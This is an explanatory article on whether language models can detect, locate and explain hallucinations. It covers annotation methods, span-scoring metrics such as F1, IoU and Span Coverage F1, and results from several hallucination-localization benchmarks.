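# Can language models locate a hallucination and explain why it is wrong?

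## What detecting, locating and explaining a hallucination each require

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Some of what it writes is wrong, and the wrong parts usually read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call generated content a hallucination when it is false or when the material it should rest on does not support it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now generate far too much text with these models to check it all by hand. The checking therefore often falls to another language model.

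A model checking a text for hallucinations can be given up to three tasks. Detection is deciding whether the text contains any hallucination. Localization is identifying the part that is wrong. Explanation is giving a rationale, which is the model's reason for calling that part wrong. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others, as a short invented conversation can illustrate.

Suppose a town library gives its chat assistant a fact sheet that lists 1931 as the year the library opened and 1958 as the year it got its reading room. A conversation then has three messages, or turns. In turn 1, the assistant writes: "The library opened in 1913, and the reading room followed in 1958." In turn 2, a visitor asks how old the library was when it got its reading room. In turn 3, the assistant answers that the library opened in 1913, so it was 45 years old. The assistant subtracted correctly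 but used the wrong opening year, and the correct answer is 27.

### False, unsupported, or both

Hallucinations come in two kinds, which can overlap. A factual error conflicts with facts about the world. A faithfulness error conflicts with the supplied source, conversation or tool output, or goes beyond it. If the library's fact sheet is accurate, "1913" is both. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, makes much the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations.

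A claim that is true but absent from the source separates them. Suppose the assistant had also mentioned the reading room's glass roof. The roof is there, but the sheet has nothing about it, so the remark is true and still a faithfulness error. This is the normal rule for summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, counts unfaithful statements in a summary as hallucinated "even if factually correct". The rule is reasonable because people read a summary as an account of the document, and a judge that has only the document can't tell true additions from false ones.

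Contradicting a source is also different from adding a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes. Papers in this field often call the first an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the difference with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, while one adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic.

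Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium* that content can be supported by its context and still conflict with world knowledge. If the library had misprinted its own opening year, an assistant that copied the misprint would be faithful to its source but wrong.

The definition became this complicated because researchers kept widening it. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) then applied it to any part of a summary that the input document does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. Once models were answering questions from memory, without a source document, researchers extended the word to cover false statements.

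Researchers still disagree about particular cases because the term "hallucination" has been stretched. Liu and colleagues give a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose deciding, before labelling anything, what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

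Some researchers prefer to leave factual errors out of the definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. If a user gives the model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination. The distinction is useful to people who build models, because the two faults need different repairs. It is less practical for checking text, since a checker can rarely search the training data of the model that wrote it.

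### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is a language model that assesses a text, usually one that another model wrote. It always receives the text and, depending on the task, may also receive a source document, the conversation so far, or the full record of an agent's run. Sometimes the prompt includes a correct answer to compare against, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In the library example, a judge with the fact sheet can check the text against it. Without the sheet, the judge would need to know when the library opened, and the conversation wouldn't help, because turn 3 agrees with turn 1.

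What comes back can be a bare yes or no, or a good deal more. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, give the judge some background knowledge, the dialogue history and a response. They instruct it to go through the response segment by segment, then give a verdict, identify the hallucinated segment and explain the problem. (Their labels need some care: they reserve "factuality" for responses that contradict the supplied knowledge and "faithfulness" for responses that the knowledge cannot verify. Both are faithfulness errors in the sense used above.)

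*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines the task more formally. The input is a text, a list of error categories, a set of guidelines and a source, which may be empty. The output is a list of annotations ⟨s, e, c, r⟩, where s and e are the start and end of the marked span, c is its category and r is an optional reason. An empty list means the model found no errors. The model writes the reason before the marked words. Because a language model generates text in order, the reason can then influence which words it marks.

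Now give the library conversation and the fact sheet to three different judges.

One judge answers that there is a hallucination in turn 3, because the library was 27 years old, not 45. The judge is right that there is a hallucination and right about the age, but the wrong date first appeared in turn 1, and turn 3 only inherited it. Anyone who corrects only turn 3 leaves "1913" in turn 1, and it may carry over into the next question. Turn 3 does contain a false date, so it would be a correct answer if the task were to list every false statement. The instructions therefore have to specify whether the judge should list every false statement or find where the error began. For agent records, Qiu and colleagues instruct the judge in the prompt to mark the earliest hallucinated turn as the root and label later turns that inherit the error as propagation.

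Another judge picks out "1913" in turn 1. Its stated reason is that the fact sheet gives 1958 as the year the library opened. The location is correct, so a test that scored only locations would give this judge full marks. But the reason is a misreading of the fact sheet, because 1958 is the date it gives for the reading room. A correction based on that reason would replace one wrong date with another and change the answer in turn 3 to zero years.

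A judge that gets everything right also picks out "1913" in turn 1. It explains that the sheet has 1931, and adds that turn 3 repeats the mistake and calculates the 45 years from it.

All of these judges return the same verdict, so a test of detection alone can't distinguish them. It also couldn't distinguish them from a fourth judge that answered "yes" because it wrongly believed the reading room dated from 1960. Detection requires only a correct yes or no, however the judge arrived at it. To locate the error, a judge has to check each claim separately and, in a conversation, trace a repeated claim back to where it first appeared. To explain the error, the judge also has to state what the source contains instead, or which fact the claim conflicts with.

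### Characters, spans, turns and steps

A hallucination's location can be given in units of different sizes, the finest in common use being the character. *SOPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find hallucinations, defines each hallucinated stretch by its start and end positions in the text. Counting from zero, "1913" in turn 1 starts at character 22 and ends just before character 26. A continuous stretch of characters or words is called a span.

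Which span to mark is less obvious. Strictly speaking, only the last two digits of "1913" are wrong. One annotator might mark the year, another "opened in 1913", and a third the whole clause, even if all three understand the error. Guidelines are meant to narrow the choice. Those in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) call for the smallest span that must be replaced to make the statement correct and grammatical, which for the library is "1913".

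Under this rule, the correct span for the same false words depends on what actually happened, as the clinical guidelines explain. Suppose a summary tells a patient "We performed an esophageal-gastro-duodenoscopy", but the hospital notes record no such examination. Normally the annotator marks only the name of the procedure. If the patient had no procedure at all, there is no correct name to replace it with, so the annotator must also mark "performed an". The scoring rule determines how much a judge loses for choosing a slightly different boundary.

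Larger units avoid some of this trouble but lose precision. Marking the whole sentence in turn 1 catches the false date but also marks the true one about the reading room. Some researchers instead split a text into claims, which are single checkable statements that need not match any particular stretch of words. Belikova and Rykov observe that fine marks can usually be merged into a judgment on a sentence or a whole response, but that a judgment on a whole response can't be turned into a location without further work.

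Some errors have no single wrong word. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news text in which the police investigate Philips, a seller on Amazon, and conclude that the seller can continue operating without restrictions. The summary says the police ordered Amazon to cease operations. The wrong company is easy to mark because it is one name, but the reversed conclusion is much harder. Changing "cease" to "continue" doesn't repair it, since the police didn't order anybody to continue either. Marking the full phrase about the police order could imply that somebody else gave the order.

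They solve this by dropping the highlighting and having the judge describe each error in a sentence. For example, the judge might write that the company closes on police orders in the summary but may continue operating in the text. This description gives both the location of the error and the reason it is wrong, but comparing two descriptions is harder than comparing two pairs of numbers.

An omission leaves no words to mark. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors, annotators type the missing content into the translation and highlight it. An omission alone isn't a hallucination, because a hallucination is something the model generated, but this method shows that annotators can assign a location even to missing text.

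For agents, the usual unit is the step. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching or running code, and reading the results. The full record of its run is a trajectory. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory as a sequence of steps, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation.

If the library assistant were an agent, it might make the same mistake over three steps. In step 1 it fetches the fact sheet, which gives the date as 1931. In step 2 it misreads the date as 1913 and has a calculator subtract that from 1958. In step 3 it reports 45 years. Both tools worked properly. The judge should name step 2 as the root step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the final result right. But step 2 includes a thought, a tool call and a result, so the rationale is needed to identify the misread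 date as the cause and rule out the calculator.

### What people do with a location and a reason

The most direct use of a hallucination's location and explanation is correction. Huang and Lane (2026) observe in *SHAM-Bench* that a judge that marks spans lets an editor keep the supported content, whereas a verdict on the whole response leaves little choice but to reject all of it. In turn 1, the location shows the editor which four characters to change, and the explanation supplies the replacement, "1931".

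*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight the assistant then proposes will be wrong, and this may only show several turns after the misreading. Restarting would clear the error but also discard everything the traveller had correctly explained, which is a greater loss in a long conversation, while carrying on would keep the error. The paper's method estimates how likely each earlier interpretation is to be the source of the error. It deletes an interpretation when the estimate is high, checks it with the user when the estimate is middling, and otherwise keeps it.

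A location and a reason also save work for human reviewers, who can check one date against one line of the fact sheet instead of rereading everything. This is only true if the reason is sound, because a hurried reviewer could easily accept the claim that the library opened in 1958 after seeing that number on the sheet.

Developers can also use locations in training, to teach a model to avoid only the wrong words in an answer. A misplaced mark then trains the model to avoid something true. When debugging an agent, blaming the wrong step wastes effort. A developer who blames step 3 of the library run will look for a fault in how the agent words its answers, when the agent had already misread the date in step 2.

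## How correct locations are labelled and scored

To test whether a judge can locate hallucinations, a researcher needs texts in which the correct location is already known. This location is called the gold label, and there are two main ways to get one. People can mark the errors they find in model-written text, or the researcher can insert an error into a correct text. The researcher must then decide how much credit to give a judge for marking almost the right words.

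### Marking natural errors by hand

The best reason to collect natural errors is that they are the ones a judge will encounter in use. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions. After a trial round and a revision of the guidelines, three people read each text and marked the smallest stretches that would have to change. Each token (a word or a piece of one) was given the gold label "hallucinated" if at least two of the three had marked it.

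The voters often disagreed about whether a text contained any hallucination. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.39 and 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Annotators also overlook errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started from summaries that other people had labelled and asked a language model to suggest errors those people had missed. The researchers then accepted or rejected each suggestion. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries labelled "consistent" contained at least one error. Under the old labels, a judge that found one of the added errors would have lost marks for it. The new labels still omit any error that both the people and the model missed. The researchers also dropped 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, so the benchmark probably has fewer ambiguous cases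 than ordinary summaries do.

Some natural errors have no exact location to mark. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark the spans containing errors in 40 hallucinated medical answers. The models' labels agreed closely, with an average F1 of 0.87 between pairs. (F1 combines the share of marked items that are right with the share of right items that are marked.) A human expert then checked 18 of the answers and fully accepted the marked span in only one, and partly in another. Most of the answers had reversed the whole conclusion of their source, which leaves no single wrong phrase to mark, as with the police decision about Philips. The check was small, but it shows that models' labels can agree closely and still be wrong.

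### Writing errors into correct text

Qiu and colleagues chose not to rely on natural errors because such errors are infrequent and unpredictable, differ from model to model, and are expensive to mark. For their benchmark, HaluCheck, they had language models alter correct material. In a Wikipedia passage about an Israeli music duo formed in 2010, for example, the duo became Norwegian and the year became 1985. The program that makes the change also saves the original words, which records both the location of the error and its correction.

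This method also lets researchers control difficulty. The false nationality is an easy case, and a harder one changed a record's catalogue number from 20-1637 to 20-1638. For agent runs, the researchers changed a single turn and had the later turns rewritten to fit, so the run still made sense and the error had a known starting point.

A recorded location can still be a bad label, because the change made there may not have produced a real error. A judge that correctly finds no error there could then lose marks. Qiu and colleagues checked 100 samples from each part of the benchmark by hand. About 98% of the changes to ordinary text were valid in both English and Chinese, but for agent records the figure was 92% in English and 84% in Chinese.

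The larger doubt is whether injected errors resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues also built a set of 300 medical statements with one injected error each. They concede that these errors are cleaner and more isolated than many natural ones, but treat the set as a minimum requirement, because a method that can't find a single clean error is unlikely to find a messy one. CH-Wang and colleagues found that detectors trained on artificial errors did poorly on natural ones.

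An injected error might also change the style of the text, which a judge could detect without checking any facts. Qiu and colleagues tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In Chinese, altered and original texts had almost the same perplexity (16.74 and 16.67). In English, the altered texts had slightly higher perplexity (12.14 against 11.05), so a small difference in style may remain.

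They also ran 14 models on their own benchmark and on sets of natural hallucinations. On ordinary text, models that were more accurate on the benchmark also tended to be more accurate on natural hallucinations, with correlations of 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English. On English agent records, the correlation was only 0.17 for accuracy but 0.69 for F1. This is decent evidence that injected errors in ordinary text can be used to rank models at detection. The comparison covered only verdicts on whole texts and whole runs, so it is not direct evidence about localization.

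Belikova and Rykov use the term "semi-natural" for a compromise between the two methods. The researcher withholds a document that a model needs to answer a question, then collects whatever the model makes up. This produces many errors that are the model's own, but it over-represents the mistakes a model makes when it lacks information. Someone still has to mark where the errors are.

### Scoring a near miss

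Suppose the library's assistant had written "The town library opened on 3 March 1913", but the fact sheet gives 3 May 1931. An annotator marks "on 3 March 1913", which is four tokens if every word or number counts as one. One judge marks the whole sentence, all eight tokens, and another marks only "March 1913".

The usual scores compare two sets of tokens: P, the tokens the judge marked, and G, the tokens in the gold label.

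precision = tokens in both P and G ÷ tokens in P

recall = tokens in both P and G ÷ tokens in G

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The judge that marked the whole sentence has a precision of 4/8 and a recall of 4/4, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The judge that marked "March 1913" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, which gives the same F1 even though the first judge marked too much and the second too little.

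Another common score is overlap divided by union, often called IoU, for "intersection over union":

IoU = tokens in both P and G ÷ tokens in P, G or both

Both judges score 0.5 (4/8 or 2/4). For any single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank predictions in the same order. An F1 of 0.67 therefore represents the same performance as an IoU of 0.5, even though it looks much better.

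Exact match is stricter. A predicted span counts only if it starts and ends exactly where the gold span does, so both judges get no credit. Researchers then calculate precision, recall and F1 over whole spans instead of tokens. Many rules are possible between requiring an exact match and accepting any overlap. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that draw on software tools, counts a span as correct if its IoU with a gold span is above 0.75. *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers errors in scientific peer reviews, reports both exact match and a lenient score that needs only one shared token.

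Belikova and Rykov propose a score that treats marking too much differently from marking too little. They call it Span Coverage F1, and it asks whether each predicted span lies completely inside a gold span:

coverage precision = predicted spans that lie inside a gold span ÷ all predicted spans

coverage recall = gold spans that contain a whole predicted span ÷ all gold spans

Span Coverage F1 = 2 × coverage precision × coverage recall ÷ (coverage precision + coverage recall)

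"March 1913" lies inside the gold span, so both parts are 1 and the score is 1. The whole sentence extends beyond the gold span, so both parts and the score are 0. A narrower answer gets full marks because annotators often mark a region that contains the error rather than the smallest possible error, and a judge shouldn't be penalized for being more specific. That seems fair here, because the day of the month was correct and only "March 1913" needs to change.

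The table adds a judge that marks only "1913".

| Scoring rule | Whole sentence | "March 1913" | "1913" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 over tokens | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct if IoU is above 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct if one token is shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the judge that marked "1913" gets full marks for Span Coverage F1 even though it missed the false month. Belikova and Rykov demonstrate the problem themselves by predicting a single character inside each gold span. These predictions cover 3.1% of the gold text on average and earn a perfect Span Coverage F1, while their IoU is 0.031. They recommend reporting their score together with one that measures the amount of overlap.

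A judge's score depends as much on the gold label as on the scoring rule. If the annotator had marked the smallest span that needs changing, "March 1913", the judge that chose those words would get full marks under every rule in the table, and the F1 of the judge that marked the whole sentence would fall from 0.67 to 0.40.

Smaller decisions in the scoring can also change a result. Chen and colleagues compare only words of four or more letters and ignore numbers, so a gold span consisting of "1913" would leave them nothing to score. They also subtract the score a random choice would get, because a long unit is more likely to hit the error by luck. In HaluCheck, a judge that wrongly passes a text as clean misses all of its gold spans, so the span score includes failures of detection. But the benchmark's score for finding the first bad turn in an agent record counts only the hallucinated runs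 that the judge has correctly flagged, so a judge that flags a few easy runs and misses the rest could still score well.

### How closely people agree with each other

Mu-SHROOM, a dataset from a 2025 research competition, contains answers that language models gave to general questions in 14 languages. It stores each annotator's spans separately, which preserves disagreements that a single gold label per text would hide. Researchers can see what share of the annotators marked a given character and build a gold label from a majority, from everything that anyone marked, or in some other way.

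Belikova and Rykov measured how a person would score if treated as a judge. They used the 154 English answers, which have 1,665 sets of spans, about 11 per answer. They removed one annotator at a time and scored that person's marks against a gold label made from the others' marks. One version of the label contained the characters that a majority of the others had marked. Another, the union, contained every character that at least one had marked.

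| Score | One annotator against the majority | One annotator against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| F1 over characters | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| IoU over characters | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Exact match is low against the majority and close to zero against the union, because hardly anyone marks a region as wide as ten people's marks combined. Span Coverage F1 is higher against the union, because marks are more likely to fall inside a wider region. The researchers also adapted a rule from software for finding text in images, which requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the gold span. Under that rule, the score dropped from 0.574 against the majority to 0.239 against the union. All these differences come from the choice of gold label and scoring formula, since the annotators' marks were the same throughout.

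Part of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. Among 6,280 pairs of annotators who marked different text in the same answer, 1,403 (22.3%) marked the same number of spans, with one annotator's spans inside the other's. These annotators probably noticed the same errors but drew the boundaries differently. The other pairs' spans partly overlapped, didn't touch, or differed in number, so some of these annotators may have disagreed about what was wrong.

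Agreement was even lower in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same material. Their F1 was 0.340 when only the overlap of the spans counted, and 0.199 when they also had to assign the same type of error. Google's model Gemma 3 scored 0.157 and 0.069 on the same measures against one of these people. This was much worse than the second person did, so disagreement among annotators doesn't explain every low score.

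### What a score of 0.5 means

A model that scores 0.5 against a majority label on the English part of Mu-SHROOM may be better or worse than the typical annotator, depending on the metric. The typical annotator scores 0.288 on exact match F1, 0.561 on IoU and 0.653 on F1 over characters. The IoU figure also depends on the averaging. It is 0.561 when each answer is scored separately and the scores are averaged, but 0.455 when all the answers are pooled into one calculation.

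The average score also doesn't show what share of the errors a model found. A model can average 0.5 by finding every error but marking the boundaries badly, or by marking half the errors perfectly and missing the rest. An editor could work with the rough boundaries, but would have to reread everything to catch the missed errors.

A token-level score means little unless the reader knows how much of the text was hallucinated. A score near 0.5 may not require any skill. According to Huang and Lane, about a third of the words in Mu-SHROOM's English answers are hallucinated. In an answer with that share, a judge that marks every word as hallucinated has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. If only 3% of the words were hallucinated, the same judge would have an F1 of 0.06.

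The human figures are useful for comparison, but a model can score above them, and doing so doesn't prove that it finds errors better than a person does. Each figure compares one person with a group. A majority vote cancels out individual habits, such as always including the preposition before a date, so a model without those habits can agree with the group more closely than most of its members do. CH-Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict hallucinated tokens from the internal activity of Llama 2 as it wrote. At marking spans, the probes equalled or beat an expert annotator on two of the three writing tasks. However, they were trained on the same kind of labels that they were later scored on, so they may have learned the annotators' conventions as well as how to find errors.

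### Letting a second model do the matching

In the benchmark by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, judges describe errors in sentences, so their answers can't be scored by counting tokens. Instead, GPT-4o received the judge's descriptions and the gold descriptions and paired those that referred to the same error. The researchers compared its pairings with human pairings for outputs on 140 summaries. Of the pairs GPT-4o made, 95% were right, and it found 92% of the pairs that the humans had made. That is accurate enough for most comparisons, but GPT-4o was also one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers.

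Qiu and colleagues use a second model, Qwen3.5, to check whether the span a judge marks refers to the same false content as the labelled span. A mechanical rule that accepts any overlap would reward a judge for marking a whole paragraph with one wrong date in it. Qwen3.5 was stricter than this rule, lowering the average span F1 of the 14 models tested from 44.4 to 36.8 out of 100. In a separate comparison, replacing Qwen3.5 with another model, GLM-4.7, lowered the average further, from 37.4 to 32.1.

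A reader could mistake such a difference for a difference between judges, when only the matching model had changed. The judges' ranking was much more stable than their scores. Span F1 scores under the rule and under Qwen3.5 had a correlation of 0.97, and those under the two matching models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, had a correlation of 0.99. This gives some support to comparisons within one benchmark, but not to comparisons of scores across benchmarks. The agreement between the two matching models is less independent than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues had used both to write and filter the injected errors.

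Corrections were harder to grade consistently than locations. When a judge had found a span, the researchers also scored whether it supplied the right replacement. The average score was 62.6% under the mechanical rule and 47.1% with Qwen3.5 as the grader, and the correlation between the two graders' scores was only 0.65. A ranking of models by how well they correct errors could therefore change considerably with the choice of grader.

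## Locating claims that a source document does not support

A judge that has the source document needs no outside knowledge. The library's fact sheet contains everything needed to check "1913", and any claim that goes beyond the sheet is an error by definition. Hallucinations should therefore be easiest to locate in this setting. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models usually found the right part of the text but often marked far too much or too little of it. They had particular trouble with claims that were true but missing from the source.

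### Prompted models and trained detectors

Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench by combining six datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated words. It has 6,461 texts from six tasks: summarizing, translating, writing biographies, describing database records in prose, and answering questions with or without a source. Where the original task had no source, GPT-5 retrieved reference material so that every judge had something to compare the text with. The annotators worked without that material, so some of their marks may depend on facts it doesn't contain.

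The simplest judge is a general-purpose model, here GPT-5-mini, prompted to compare the text with the source and copy out the unsupported words. The alternative is to train a smaller model on marked examples, and Huang and Lane tested four such detectors on span-level detection. The RAGTruth detector is a Llama 2 model trained on about 18,000 texts from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and record descriptions that people marked by hand. LettuceDetect learned from the same dataset, but it labels each token as hallucinated or not instead of writing out the wrong words. FAVA learned from passages with injected errors, and the PsiloQA detector learned from answers that GPT-4o had marked.

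The table gives F1 over tokens for some of the datasets, and the mean of the six task scores.

| Judge | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries | Biographies | Mean of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| RAGTruth detector | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.354 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.198 | 0.482 |
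| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.244 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.363 | 0.239 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest mean score because it does well on texts that resemble its training data. RAGTruth supplies about 41% of SHAM-Bench and appears in three of the six tasks. On FaithBench, which contains summaries by ten language models, the detector's score falls from 0.835 to 0.323 even though the task is the same. GPT-5-mini's task scores vary less, from 0.402 to 0.603, and it is the best judge on all three tasks that contain no RAGTruth texts.

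A trained detector also learns how much text to mark. On average, 3% of a RAGTruth summary is hallucinated, against 47% in the Zhou dataset, whose summaries come from systems older than today's language models. The RAGTruth detector marks too little in the Zhou summaries. The PsiloQA detector does well on them, but it marks far too much in RAGTruth's answers, where hallucinations are rare, because 96% of its training texts contained a hallucination. Developers choosing between these detectors would need to know roughly how often their own texts contain hallucinations, but they usually want the detector to find that out.

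The score of 0.865 is also inflated, because SHAM-Bench scores each text separately, averages the results, and gives full marks to a judge that marks nothing in a clean text. If 80 out of 100 answers are clean, a judge that never marks anything scores 0.80. RAGTruth's official measure, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), is precision, recall and F1 over characters. *SOPO* reports this measure with the characters of all texts pooled, so leaving a clean text unmarked adds nothing to the score. On this measure, LettuceDetect scores 0.644 on the answers and 0.446 on the summaries, compared with 0.833 and 0.695 in SHAM-Bench.

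Trained detectors still score higher than prompted models on RAGTruth when characters are pooled across the whole test set. LettuceDetect scores 0.589, while prompted GPT-5 scores 0.429, GPT-5-mini 0.442 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 0.518. *SOPO* introduces a detector with only 4 billion parameters that scores highest, at 0.633. During its training, a larger model reads each poor attempt and may ask a guiding question that doesn't reveal the answer, and the detector then tries again. The reward shrinks with each extra attempt, so the detector learns to work without hints.

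The guiding questions account for a small part of the result. Before training on any RAGTruth labels, the model that *SOPO* started from scored 0.436, about the same as GPT-5. Ordinary training on those labels raised the score to 0.587, and reinforcement learning without the guiding questions brought it to 0.602. Most of the lead over GPT-5 therefore came from learning what RAGTruth's annotators tended to mark.

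### What reasoning adds

Letting GPT-5-mini reason before answering raised its mean in SHAM-Bench from 0.425 to 0.498. The gain was largest for descriptions of database records, where F1 rose from 0.321 to 0.528. Recall on that task rose only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.64, but precision nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51, so reasoning helped mainly by keeping the model from marking correct text.

Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, gained more from reasoning, going from 0.298 to 0.442. Without reasoning, it averaged 0.13 on clean texts, so it wrongly marked something in about 87% of them. With reasoning, it did so in about 33%. By contrast, the non-reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B rarely marked anything. It scored 0.28 on texts with hallucinations, while the reasoning version scored 0.39.

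Huang and Lane's results include exceptions to the improvement, which they describe as covering every model and task. Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies and translations. OLMo fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on answers based on a source, possibly because a judge that rarely marks anything scores well where hallucinations are rare. They also tried improving the prompts automatically, which left GPT-5-mini's mean at 0.497, but the optimizer had only five examples per task to learn from, so this is a weak test.

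### Loose boundaries, bad labels and real misses

To find out how much of GPT-5-mini's low span score comes from badly placed boundaries, Huang and Lane counted the gold spans that the model's marks overlapped at least partly. There were 7,542 out of 10,066, or 74.9%. They conclude that many apparent errors are really disagreements about boundaries. The sentence-level score supports this conclusion, since the model reaches 0.691 when it only has to pick out the right sentences.

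But a model can overlap a gold span without locating the error precisely. The gold spans average about seven words, and when GPT-5-mini marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words. Two people may disagree about whether a span should include a preposition, but a judge that marks 30 words when seven are wrong has only identified the sentence containing the error. On the English answers in Mu-SHROOM, GPT-5-mini covered 94% of the hallucinated words on average, but only 55% of the words it marked were hallucinated.

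It missed the remaining 2,524 gold spans entirely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these by cause, and it attributed 64% to labelling errors, judging that the source did support the marked words, that they were a fair paraphrase, or that the mark was a stray fragment. It classed another 14% as overgeneralizations and 11% as unsupported details, such as calling a restaurant "casual" when the ambience field in its record is blank. The rest were mostly misattributed facts (7%) and subjective language (3%).

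If GPT-5.4's judgments are correct, GPT-5-mini missed only about 900 valid spans and overlapped with 89% of them. But the two models come from the same company and probably fail to recognize some of the same errors.

If GPT-5-mini wrongly judged a claim to be supported, GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake and attributed the disagreement to an annotation error. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's categories by hand, and Huang and Lane call them approximate. GPT-5.4 also reviewed only the spans that GPT-5-mini missed, so any incorrect labels among the spans it at least partly marked are still in the count.

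Relabelling by hand gives firmer evidence of bad labels, but it mainly reveals errors that annotators left unmarked. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth texts raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. When they relabelled a larger part of RAGTruth themselves, they found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels had.

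This affects comparisons between trained and prompted judges. In *SOPO*'s results, GPT-5 found 71% of the hallucinated characters in RAGTruth and LettuceDetect found 54%, but GPT-5 scored lower overall because only 31% of the characters it marked were in the gold label. Some of the others were presumably real errors that the annotators missed. A detector trained on the same annotators' labels can learn to miss similar errors, which raises its score on the test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which introduces the carefully annotated benchmark TRIVIA+, also finds that a basic prompted judge is competitive with popular detectors and that noisy labels hurt detection.

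Locating unsupported claims remains difficult even with better labels. RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' multi-step checking system, reached a span F1 of only 0.475 against their corrected labels.

### True claims that the source does not contain

Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoided the boundary problem by having judges describe each error in a sentence. Their benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 contain at least one error. They also considered splitting each summary into claims and marking each one right or wrong, but a single claim can be wrong in several ways. In the Philips example, if the claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" were only marked wrong, an editor would still need a description to know whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong.

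People find it hard to write good descriptions too. The summaries came with explanations from an earlier project, but the researchers could use only about a quarter of them unchanged. Many covered several errors at once, and some objected to things the source supported. One annotator rejected the phrase "the past decade" although the source gave figures for the school years from 2006-07 to 2015-16. The researchers then searched for overlooked errors, which increased the total by 31%.

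Peisakhovsky and colleagues published the final version of the study in July 2026, but all four models they tested date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. With a prompt to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1, 0.67, followed by GPT-4o (0.59), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.57) and Llama 3.1 405B (0.56). Claude flagged errors much more readily with this prompt than with a plain one, which raised the share of errors it found from 26% to 67% but lowered its precision from 0.78 to 0.66.

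The models' mistakes are more informative today than their scores. The researchers read 100 false alarms from each model and found two common kinds. In one, the model failed to see that the source implied a claim. In the other, it objected that the summary had left something out, although the prompt told it to check only what the summary contained. For example, a model might object that the sentence "The library opened in 1931" doesn't mention the reading room, which is true but doesn't mean that anything in the sentence is hallucinated.

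They also read 150 missed errors from each model. For all four models, the most common kind was a true claim that the source didn't contain. In one example, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but the source doesn't give the name. The library's glass roof is an error of the same kind.

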